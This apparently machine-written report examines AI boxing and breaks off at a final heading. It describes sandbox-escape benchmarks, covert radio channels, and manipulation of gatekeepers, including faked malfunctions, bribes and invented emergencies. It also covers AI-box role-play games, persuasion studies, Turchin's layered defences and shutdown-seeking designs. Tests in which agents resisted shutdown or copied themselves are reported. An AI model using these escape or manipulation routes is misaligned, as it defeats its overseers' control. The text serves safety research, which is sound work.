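# AI boxing: how capable a system it can contain, and the case for backing it with an international pause

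## What AI boxing is and what its supporters claim for it

AI boxing means running an AI system so that it can reach networks, machines and people only through channels its operators have chosen. Researchers also call it containment or confinement, terms that *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats as synonyms for boxing. The idea dates back to at least 1993, when the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued against it.

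Boxing is meant for developers who have a potentially harmful AI system but cannot yet tell whether its aims match what they intended. A box is a way to test or use the system before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making those aims match. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) discuss such testing in *The AGI Containment Problem*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. They write that testing is the main way to learn what a system can do and what its aims are, but that testing a capable enough system may itself be dangerous. They want a container that makes the tests safe to run.

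Suppose a laboratory installs a model on one computer in a locked room. The computer has no network cable or wireless hardware, and this physical separation from outside networks is called an air gap. The model runs inside a sandbox, a software environment that limits what a program can access on the computer and network around it. Six staff members may type in questions and read the model's text replies. They are called gatekeepers, and they could let the model out or act on what it says. A model that only answers questions in this way is called an oracle.

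Most boxes in use today are much looser. Companies run models as agents that execute code, edit files and use networks, typically inside a software sandbox with no air gap. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent can already run code inside the sandbox, an ability a human intruder would first have to gain.

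### Four routes out

A system could escape its box through a flaw in the software or hardware that encloses it. Babcock and colleagues imagine a program whose only aim is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs in that game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest value its memory can hold, 2³¹ − 1. A capable program would have reason to look for the same bugs, and then for bugs in the computer that simulates the game console, where it might be able to store a larger number. It would end up running code on an ordinary server, even though escape was never its goal.

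Marchand and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured this route directly. They built 18 tasks in which a model sits inside a container, a common and fairly light kind of sandbox, and has to read a file on the machine outside. The researchers gave each container a known weakness and surrounded it with a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in case the model got out. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 56% of its runs. Claude Mythos Preview, announced the following April, solved every task at least once in five tries, and in all 14 of its failed runs the sandbox had crashed. These results aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of runs and the second counts tasks solved at least once, and the later model was allowed to work through far more text. Still, within five months models had nearly reached the limit of what the test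 could measure. Every planted weakness was a documented one, so the results show a danger for carelessly configured or unpatched sandboxes but are weaker evidence about well-maintained ones. But the models also found four ways out that the researchers had not planned, two of which used default login details left on the virtual machine.

The second route is a covert channel, a path that leaks information though nobody meant it to carry any. A computer gives off faint radio waves as it works, and a program can vary its calculations so that the waves carry a signal. The locked room's air gap doesn't block them, though a metal enclosure (a Faraday cage) might. Babcock and colleagues add deleted files that linger on a disk and messages hidden inside images. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) restates the textbook rules for confining a program, which require a supervisor to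 ensure that whatever enters a covert channel conforms to the program user's specifications. A supervisor can do that only for channels somebody has thought of. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), asks how many of his readers had thought of the radio waves before he mentioned them. However, a covert channel can help a system escape only if someone or something receives the signal.

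A boxed system could also escape by manipulating its human gatekeepers. In a 2015 talk, transcribed on Amara as *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that human hackers routinely get across air gaps by talking to employees, for instance by posing as the IT department and asking for account details. A boxed system could fake a malfunction so that programmers open it up and read whatever it has prepared for them. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, lists other approaches, such as offering its liberator wealth, or predicting a disaster and claiming afterwards that it could have prevented it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of boxing, has role-played the AI in text chats and persuaded some human gatekeepers to release him. Operators can reduce this risk by restricting the conversation. The strictest policy in Babcock's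 slides for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a small number of multiple-choice questions, which leaves a system only a few bits of output with which to persuade anyone.

The fourth route is through people, who carry the system's influence out of the box, so the system does not have to escape. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe it on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* In their example, the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who hopes to get miraculous new technology from it. To build that technology, Alice has to carry out many steps she does not fully understand, which lets the AI act in the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares write that burying the computer in concrete would avoid this, but then it is "safe, but useless".

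The strength of this argument depends on what the staff ask the system for. It is strongest for a new machine or medicine whose workings none of them can follow, and weaker for a mathematical proof, which a small, separate program can check line by line. An operator who accepts only checkable answers reduces this risk but gets less use from the system.

### Limiting what a system can do, and shaping what it wants

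In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses boxing alongside other methods for controlling a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best humans at practically every intellectual task. He sorts these methods into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

AI boxing is a form of capability control. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, quote Bostrom's definition, in which the system can affect the outside world "only through some restricted preapproved channel". This covers both physical containment, such as a locked room, and informational containment, which limits what text may pass in and out.

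Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that it does better by cooperating. In a version Danaher sets out, the system values only secret strings of numbers, which its operators hand over one at a time. The first string is worth 99% of all the satisfaction the system can ever have, the second is worth 99% of the remainder, and so on. At any moment, all the strings after the next one are together worth only about 1% of the satisfaction still available. If disobedience adds one percentage point to the risk of losing the next string, the expected loss is about as large as the value of all the later strings combined, so a long plot is not worth the risk. Bostrom doubts that this is enough, because the system might come to distrust the people who hold the strings, or worry about who will replace them, and take precautions of its own.

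Stunting means handicapping the system with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow diet of data. Too much stunting leaves an ordinary dumb program, while a system that is stunted too little can overcome the handicap. Even with narrow data, a strong reasoner could infer a good deal about the world from, say, facts about peptide chemistry. Tripwires shut the system down automatically when it meets set conditions. They can monitor its behaviour (with a radio detector in the locked room, for example), its abilities (by checking for a jump in test scores) or its internal processing. Bostrom worries partly that developers may lose patience with a tripwire that keeps halting their project.

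Motivation selection also comes in four forms. Developers can write down the system's values or rules directly. They can give it modest ambitions, which Bostrom calls domesticity. They can specify a procedure for arriving at the right values instead of specifying the values themselves. Or they can start with a system whose motives are already humane and raise its intelligence.

Bostrom gives capability control a supporting role. *Superintelligence 20*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, summarises him as calling it a short-term measure, after which people will have to select the motives of AIs. In the talk on Amara, he said of a boxed superintelligence, "Sooner or later, it will out", and concluded that it must share our values by then. Later writers have given boxing more credit. *Option control* accepts that some control over motives may be necessary, but still considers limits on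 an AI's options very important to examine, even for superintelligence. Kaindl and Ferdigg, who approach the subject as engineers, think present methods will most likely be enough to specify capability controls, but that specifying good motives will be much harder. I think this difference in difficulty accounts for much of boxing's appeal.

 

### Three claims that people run together

Disputes about boxing often mix up three claims. The first is that boxing never works against a capable system. Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by Roman Yampolskiy, cites a "general consensus" among researchers that nobody can maintain confinement. It also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". Chalmers means a box that lets out no information. A box that lets out a little, or that holds for two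 years, could still be worth having.

The opposite extreme is the claim that boxing can work at any level of capability. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, come close to making it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* reports, and disputes, their suggestion that many existing safeguards might stop even "an arbitrarily intelligent AI agent". The counterargument is that human attackers have already beaten several of those safeguards. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, crossed an air gap. This is a good reason to distrust the safeguards as people now run them, but it leaves open whether a better arrangement could work.

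Others take a position between these two, that boxing works up to some level of capability. Babcock and colleagues think modest containment could reduce the risks, though the heaviest kinds would be too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt, and they expect the rules to tighten as systems become more intelligent. Alexey Turchin, in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, compares a box to the layered defences of a nuclear plant and gives it a significant chance of success if the AI has limited intelligence and its operators use it a limited number of times.

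The middle claim leads to an argument about what has to come after the box:

1. Every box has a capability limit, a level of ability beyond which its operators can no longer rely on it to hold a system.
2. Capability is rising, so sooner or later some system will pass the limit of any given box.
3. A box binds only those who use it. A careful developer's box does nothing about a careless developer's system.
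4. So something other than boxing must eventually stop the rise.

People who think boxing can contain an AI of any capability reject the first step. Someone who expects progress to stall, or boxes to improve as fast as the systems inside them, could reject the second. The third is harder to deny. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) observes that even a foolproof method of control would need global enforcement, against the military incentives of nations and the commercial incentives of firms. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, compares capability control to slowing down AI research, since it helps while people look for something better, but an unboxed AI would overtake the boxed one. The notes concede that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI could do useful work and help the world reach a more stable position.

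Under a pause agreement, states would halt AI development beyond a set limit, for a period or until conditions are met. The conclusion above supports such an agreement only if researchers will not solve alignment before boxing fails, since otherwise capability could keep rising safely. Those who expect a pause to be necessary doubt that researchers will solve it in time, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* stresses that safety work takes time at every stage of development. The rest of this report examines each of these steps through experiments, designs, breaches and plans.

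### Why "level" is ambiguous

A box has several capability limits, because the four escape routes call for different skills. A system that is excellent at hacking but poor at persuasion may defeat the sandbox while the air gap and the staff hold. If the system is persuasive but poor at hacking, the staff may be the weak point and the sandbox may hold. The box fails at whichever limit the system reaches first.

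Babcock and colleagues suggest that nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system past some level of intelligence, and that past a higher level, people should handle even its log files with great care. For outputs that people put to use, the limit depends on the staff as much as on the system, because one team may be able to check a design that another team can't understand.

Even a single skill is hard to measure. Marchand and colleagues found that success at escaping rose roughly with the logarithm of the text budget they allowed, so the same model can be below a box's limit with a small budget and above it with a large one. Newer versions don't always score higher either. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. The test also left out persuasion and hardware side channels. A model that solves all 18 tasks can escape a badly maintained container,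 but its score doesn't show how long six people in a locked room could resist it.

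## The AI-box experiments and the human gatekeeper

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky began testing how well people hold out against a boxed AI, playing the AI himself. He had been arguing with people who wanted to keep a dangerous system on sealed hardware, where it could talk only to its programmers. Yudkowsky thought a mind far above human level would talk the programmers into releasing it. His opponents said they could always refuse, and couldn't imagine any words that would change their minds. So he offered to pay the person acting as gatekeeper $10 if he failed to talk his way out in a text chat.

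### The rules

The two players type to each other in private for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to stay in the conversation but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. The AI player may lie and manipulate, but can't offer or threaten anything in the real world. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases the AI. A gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint for a dangerous machine has not lost, although that might be all a real AI needs.

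Other rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper plays someone with the authority and physical means to open the box, and can't consult anyone else. The AI player decides how any test inside the story turns out, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

Both players promise to reveal only the result, unless they agree to say more. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy to stop people from reading one winning argument and deciding that it would never have worked on them. He wrote down most of these rules after the second game. The first two games had only two agreed conditions, secrecy and the minimum length, though he says he followed the later rules for the AI player in both.

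### The reported games

Nathan Russell released Yudkowsky in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean did so that July for $20. People then began offering far larger sums, such as $5,000, if he could persuade them. Yudkowsky played three more games, after checking that his opponents could afford to lose the money. He beat Carl Shulman, then lost to Russell Wallace and to a player called D. Alex, finishing with three wins in five games. He stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

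Shulman later said he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thinks Yudkowsky could not have beaten anyone with a real outside reason to win, and Yudkowsky's two losses fit that view. Shulman still supports boxing, although real stakes could also give a gatekeeper a strong reason to let an AI out, for example if the gatekeeper believes it could cure diseases.

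Other people have tried the game since. Justin Corwin ran 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself, and Bloom and Multicore record that he won many but not all. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, the pseudonymous player Tuxedage reports winning as the AI in 2013 against someone called SoundLogic, who on reflection no longer endorsed the decision to release it. Even so, Tuxedage thinks gatekeepers should win by default.

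Two more gatekeepers then agreed to pay $300 each to play, or $750 in total if they lost. Tuxedage concedes in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that both won. One, Alexei, had put his chance of losing at 2%, and the other at under 1%, but both said afterwards that they had come close to losing. Alexei had also negotiated the right to decide the facts of the story himself, and believes he would have lost under the usual rules. Tuxedage counts three wins and three losses overall, but the two posts describe only one win as the AI, and another of the three wins was as the gatekeeper.

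Most players keep their transcripts secret, but pinkgothic (2015) published the log of a win in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, though the two players rebuilt part of it from memory. Pinkgothic played a friendly AI desperate to leave its confinement. The gatekeeper had put the chance of losing at 0%. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake.

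AI players have also published accounts of their defeats. *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. In *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection*, the AI player threatened to send disgusting text until the gatekeeper typed the words that would release the AI, but still lost.

### What the games are evidence for

If the reports are true, ordinary people have sometimes persuaded a forewarned gatekeeper to open the box, even though the gatekeeper could have kept saying no. That is enough to show that people aren't safe just because they can't imagine a persuasive argument, which is how several of the losing gatekeepers had reasoned.

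Secrecy makes the reports hard to check. One reader of Datawitch's post pointed out that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or pretended to lose to draw attention to the danger of AI. Yudkowsky's losses are some evidence against this in his case, because a player who had arranged his early wins would have had little reason to go on to play games he could lose.

No one can estimate any AI's success rate from these games, because there are few of them, the players volunteered, and uneventful wins for the gatekeeper probably go unreported. A human playing the AI lacks a real system's speed and knowledge, but may know the gatekeeper personally. Both players also know that no real AI will be released. Another of Datawitch's readers suggested prisons as a better comparison, since inmates talk to guards every day and rarely get out. A third reader, who works in a hospital system, replied with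 cases of prisoners who had escaped from their escorts.

Even a low release rate would matter. If each conversation had an independent 1% chance of ending in release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations would be about 63%. Operators could reduce that chance by holding fewer conversations, or by ensuring that a persuaded gatekeeper still can't open the box.

### How persuasive language models are

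Researchers no longer need a human to play the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a human or a model.

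Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI models moved opinions another 4.6 points beyond the debaters. Most of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

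Holding an opinion about public policy is very different from deciding to break a security rule. The fourth experiment tested something slightly closer to that decision by measuring what people did with a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, a model raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Signing a petition takes a little more, because signers have to give their name and email address. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the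 two effects. A model's score at changing opinions is therefore a poor guide to whether it could get a gatekeeper to act. The effect on behaviour was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If gatekeepers are similar, a laboratory should worry most about employees who already have some sympathy for freeing the system.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) includes the closest test to a security decision. In conversations of 9 to 11 turns, 120 people made decisions with help from a model that had been given a hidden goal. In one of four scenarios, the model posed as a coding assistant and tried to obtain read and write access to the user's whole home directory. Across all four scenarios, people's decisions matched the hidden goal 65.4% of the time. Some people might have decided the same way without steering, so this figure overstates the effect of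 persuasion. The model was Gemini 3 Flash, which was built for speed, and a stronger model might have been more persuasive.

None of these participants had orders to refuse. Many people already give coding assistants access to their files, and giving a signature or part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice. A gatekeeper would have an explicit rule to follow, a warning that the system may be hostile, and a job to lose. The experiments show that persuasive ability is already a concern, because models exceed human experts at some forms of it, but they don't measure how often a model could get such a gatekeeper to break the rule.

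Operators can't easily judge how persuasive a model is from its general capability. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes an experiment with about 9,000 participants in which persuasive risk rose with capability, although smaller models could still compete. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%, and that both mattered more than model size. A fairly modest system trained to persuade could therefore be more persuasive than the gatekeeper can resist, even while the sandbox can still contain it.

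### Protecting the gatekeeper

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* observes that only a few people need to talk to a boxed system, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. The games offer some evidence that training helps. Tuxedage's anonymous opponent thought there was a large chance they would have given in if they hadn't read the posts about earlier games, which revealed Tuxedage's general approach. A real system, though, might use an approach that nobody had described. Many confident gatekeepers also lost or nearly lost, which suggests that confidence is a poor qualification for the job.

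Supporters of boxing also propose short shifts to limit how long a system can try to persuade one person. Datawitch, who held out for about four hours, asked readers to imagine doing the same for eight hours every day. But 14 minutes was enough to shift opinions in the debating experiments, and a system that remembers earlier conversations could use what it learned from them on the next person on duty.

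A waiting period might help more. A reader of *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* said he would think over a real AI's proposal for a night and ask other people, which the game forbids. SoundLogic's change of heart also suggests that waiting helps, as does a follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that the models' effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. However, they didn't measure the effect after one night, and a boxed system could invent an emergency that seemed to leave no time to wait.

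Another proposal is to restrict the system to short replies in a fixed format, with no room for stories or appeals. The slowed-down models are a partial test of this. The limits on length and speed cut their effect by 4.2 points, but they still moved opinions about as far as the coached debaters did. Stricter formats, such as the multiple-choice answers that Babcock suggested, would probably reduce the effect further, but they would also rule out most of the work a laboratory might want the system to do.

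A second model could monitor the conversation and warn the gatekeeper. Wachowiak and colleagues tested such a "warden", which sent private advice to the user but could not block anything. Although it was weaker than the model it monitored, it cut the rate at which users' decisions matched that model's hidden goal from 65.4% to 30.4%. In the file-access scenario, the rate fell by 39 percentage points. The warden also made people slightly too suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. The extra suspicion seems acceptable for a box, which is meant to be cautious, but a 30% failure rate would not be. A capable system might also learn to write messages that mislead both the warden and the gatekeeper.

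The most promising measure is to choose gatekeepers who have no means of releasing the system, or to require several people to approve a release. The system then gains little by persuading one gatekeeper to free it, unless that person can influence someone who has access. Removing every means of release is hard, however. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* warns that the action that frees a system may look harmless, such as plugging something in, especially to staff who don't understand what it does. A gatekeeper who can't release the system can also still act on its advice outside the room.

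## Oracle designs meant for limited use and limited intelligence

People build an oracle for its advice, so some of that advice has to leave the box. Designers have therefore tried to limit how intelligent the oracle is, how often people use it, and how much it remembers between answers.

### An isolated oracle that forgets

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle. They discuss precautions such as physically isolating the oracle, limiting what people ask it, and resetting it to erase its memory of earlier conversations.

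Isolation cuts off an oracle's direct routes to other computers. Limits on questions steer people away from requests whose answers they couldn't judge, such as a plan to end poverty. Resetting the oracle after each session prevents it from spreading a manipulative plan over hundreds of answers, so it has to do all its persuading in a single session.

To make each reset thorough, Babcock and colleagues want operators to restore the hardware to a pristine state after every test and never to let the AI rewrite firmware, the software built into a device. Otherwise the system could store information for its next run. Staff will still remember earlier sessions, though, and if they paste an old answer into a new question, the oracle regains some of the information the reset erased.

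Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A bad answer can do harm long after people switch the oracle off.

David Chalmers's objection, that a leakproof box is impossible or at least pointless, applies to any oracle. People have to observe a system to learn anything from it, and whatever they observe has left the box and affects them. Chalmers also thought that a superintelligence could use any information about people that got into the box to work out how to persuade them. He still recommended starting AI systems in virtual worlds, because an imperfect box might give people time at first to study early systems safely. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, answered him with a confinement protocol that was also meant to gain time, since it might delay the harm from superintelligence while people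 benefit from it.

Operators can choose how much information an oracle releases. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so 1,000 such answers carry about as much as 125 characters of plain text, roughly one long sentence. An oracle that forgets each answer would struggle to make good use of even that much. But a drug design or a working program takes far more than 1,000 bits, and people want things like these from an advanced AI.

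### Turchin's four layers

Alexey Turchin is more specific about how much ability a box could handle. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, he models his box on a nuclear power plant, where most of the safety systems exist to stop a chain reaction from running away. The equivalent in AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Turchin wants to stop that process early, because he doesn't expect any box to hold a superintelligence. His design has four layers:

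1. **Safe design.** Most commercial reactors use uranium too dilute to explode like a bomb. Similarly, developers should build an AI that halts when something goes wrong and has no wish to improve itself without limit.
2. **Monitoring.** When detectors in a reactor pick up too many neutrons, control rods drop in and stop the reaction. Turchin's circuit breakers would stop an AI that tried to read its own source code, used unusual amounts of memory, or took bait such as a fake chance to gain computing power.
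3. **Isolation.** A reactor has a concrete building around it. The AI would have no internet connection and a narrow output channel, and might live in a simulated world.
4. **Emergency measures outside the box.** Nuclear authorities have exclusion zones and iodine tablets. Against an escaped AI, Turchin suggests planting data that would trigger a hidden off switch, or starting a second AI to stop the first.

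Turchin relies most on the first two layers. The "treacherous turn" of his title is the moment when an AI that seemed cooperative begins to work against its operators. He reasons that an AI can't hide a thought before it has decided to hide it, so the decision should be readable for a time, perhaps only a millisecond. A simpler program would watch for it. This works only if the AI's thinking is readable, and Turchin conceded in 2021 that the neural networks of the day were mostly opaque. Many later models write out their reasoning as text, which a monitor can read, but the text may leave out some of what the model computes.

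Turchin expects much less from isolation. He writes that the more important defences have probably failed by the time anyone needs it, and he gives it about a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI. The fourth layer is also weaker than its nuclear counterpart, because radioactive contamination fades with distance and time, while an escaped AI would gain resources.

He guesses that a system with the combined ability of ten people could be useful and manageable. He chose ten because a boss in a small organisation controls about that many people, and he calls the figure an intuitive bet. He expects a system above the level of 1,000 people to break most of the defences. Neither figure helps an operator judge a system equal to 100 people.

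### Why both limits matter

If each of four layers fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all four fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Turchin applies the same reasoning to about 30 separate measures, each of which he assumes would fail 90% of the time. Since 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times is about 0.042, at least one measure would hold in about 96% of cases. This figure depends entirely on the measures failing independently.

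A shared cause of failure can undo the benefit of combining safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten alignment techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so the other nine techniques add nothing to the first.

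The same is true of boxes, and even a slight correlation between layers can make failure much more likely. If one time in 100 a single flaw defeats all four of Turchin's layers, such as a bug in a chip they all depend on, the box fails at least one time in 100. That is 100 times the failure rate calculated for independent layers, although each layer on its own may look as reliable as before.

High intelligence can itself be the shared cause of the layers' failure. Turchin reports an objection from Yudkowsky, who distrusts multiplying small probabilities because an agent powerful enough to get through one stage may get through them all. If nine out of ten possible AIs can't beat any layer and the tenth can beat every layer, then each layer fails against one AI in ten, and so does the whole box, however many layers it has. A limit on intelligence is meant to exclude the tenth AI. The remaining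 failures are more likely to be separate accidents, which extra layers are good at catching.

Some attacks bypass several layers at once. Babcock and colleagues warn that an AI could gain high-level control through its outputs, for example by persuading an administrator, without breaking through the software in between. Using AI systems as guards can also create a shared weakness. Turchin proposes running several copies of an AI on one task and raising the alarm if they disagree, but the copies may all make the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. AI guards may therefore become less independent as operators' need for them grows.

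Limiting how often an oracle is used matters because small risks of escape add up over many runs, as they do over many conversations with a gatekeeper. If each run has an independent chance *p* of escape, the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of escape per run | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
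| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

The top left of the table shows Turchin's own example. If people ask an oracle 1,000 questions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, they have about a 90% chance of avoiding one. The remaining 10% risk is still very high, but his point is that a finite list of questions needs only finite safety. A popular chatbot answers far more than 100,000 questions a day, so keeping to such a list rules out ordinary commercial use. He expects any containment system to break eventually if millions of AIs run for many years.

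The table may overstate the danger of repeated runs. If the one in 100,000 figure reflects uncertainty about whether a particular system can escape at all, a system that fails on its first try will probably fail on its next, and further runs add little risk. But a system that remembers its failures could learn from them, which is another reason to reset it.

Turchin suggests using the oracle once to write a narrower program, such as one that searches for life-extending drugs, and then running that program as often as needed. This reduces how often the dangerous system has to run. But someone still has to check that the program does only what they asked for.

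### An AI that wants to be switched off

A limit on intelligence helps only if operators can tell when a system is about to cross it. If they wait for clear proof that it has, the system may by then be able to stop them from shutting it down. Almost any goal could give it a reason to do so. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine given the task of fetching coffee can't do it if it is switched off.

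There is some evidence for this worry. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents tried to avoid shutdown and, in a few cases, tried to copy themselves to another machine, but it says no confirmed incidents were known outside controlled research. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), however, argues that the step from shutdown resistance to existential risk needs substantial further assumptions and evidence.

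In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes reversing the incentive by giving the AI the primary goal of being shut down, and a secondary goal of being helpful if it can't achieve that. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, just strong enough that developers would start to worry about a system able to break out of it. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. A simple, fast button between the two shuts the AI down.

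A weak AI can't get out of the inner sandbox to reach the button, so it keeps working. If an AI has worrying abilities, it breaks out, presses the button and stops. The button works like a boiler's safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high.

The inner sandbox needs an exit for every ability the developers fear. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had already suggested some in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. To detect hacking ability, they would put the shutdown button in a safe that the AI can open only by cracking its codes. To detect internet access, they would publish the shutdown procedure on a website. Conitzer adds puzzles about what other people are thinking, which would open the inner sandbox for an AI that was getting good at understanding people. Those puzzles have to be easier than manipulating the staff, so that the AI solves them first.

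A tripwire ordinarily has to catch a system that may be trying to avoid it, but an AI that wants to be shut down will try to find the tripwire.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows mathematically when an idealised agent would want to be shut down. In one version of the model, shutdown is a state that gives zero reward for ever. The agent avoids shutdown if all its other rewards are positive, because zero is then the worst result, and seeks it if they are all negative, because zero is then the best. A real language model is less predictable, because its training and other instructions also influence what it does. For example, Conitzer suggests that a model trained to complete every objective might put off its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, perhaps making major changes in the world along the way.

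### Whether the valve gives warning in time

Conitzer offers an informal proof that developers who use his design will never create a dangerous AI. He describes each AI by a list of scores, one for each ability, and makes four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous list of scores, there is a lower list that is already enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will test an AI whose scores lie between those two lists, and will finish the test before they try anything stronger.
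3. That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
4. The developers will then stop creating stronger AIs.

Suppose that escape depends only on hacking skill, and that an AI needs a score of 40 to leave the inner sandbox and 70 to leave the outer one. If developers plan to build AIs with scores of 30, 50 and 80 in turn, the second will press the button, and they will never build the third if they keep to the fourth assumption. If they go straight from 30 to 80, they will get no warning.

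Conitzer says that these assumptions are strong. The first requires developers to foresee every dangerous ability and find an easier task that goes with it. This is simple for internet access, since an AI that can visit any website can visit the one that shuts it down, but much harder for persuasion. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model's success at changing opinions did not predict how many signatures it won, so skill at puzzles about other people's thoughts could also be a poor guide to skill at manipulating them. Still, this is better than having to measure a system's general intelligence, and it gives developers a warning about the abilities they thought of, provided that progress is gradual enough.

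Progress may be uneven as well as sudden. The second assumption requires an AI that falls between the safe and dangerous levels in every ability, but newer models don't improve at everything together. Marchand and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 escaped from containers less often than the older GPT-5. The proof doesn't cover a new AI that is worse than its predecessors at hacking and far better at persuasion, unless an earlier test set off the valve.

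The third assumption depends on giving the AI the right goal, which is the problem boxing was supposed to postpone. Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing, because developers can define it as a fall in computer use below some threshold and reward the AI in training whenever it presses a button. But the AI might come to care about the button itself, and disconnect the button so that pressing it wouldn't cause a shutdown. They also concede that their approach doesn't help much with a treacherous turn.

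An unpressed button is therefore hard to interpret, because the AI may be too weak to reach it or may not want to press it. Operators could occasionally open the inner sandbox to see whether the AI shuts itself down. This would expose an AI that had failed to learn the goal, but an AI that recognised the test could press the button to hide its real aims.

An AI that wants to be shut down also poses dangers. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to either prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Conitzer's AI would try to cause it, and might manipulate people into helping. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than critics do, partly because people can always let the AI shut down. Letting it do so is easy in a laboratory,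 but Conitzer imagines a society that comes to depend on an AI before the AI reaches the button. To make this less likely, he recommends puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

The fourth assumption is that developers will pause when the valve opens. They could instead strengthen the inner sandbox after an AI shuts itself down, restart the AI and carry on. If they do this often enough, the inner sandbox will be as hard to escape as the outer one, and the valve will no longer give any warning. Conitzer fears a race over who is comfortable taking the bigger risk. His proof also can't constrain a competitor who never installed a valve.

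### The price of a strict box

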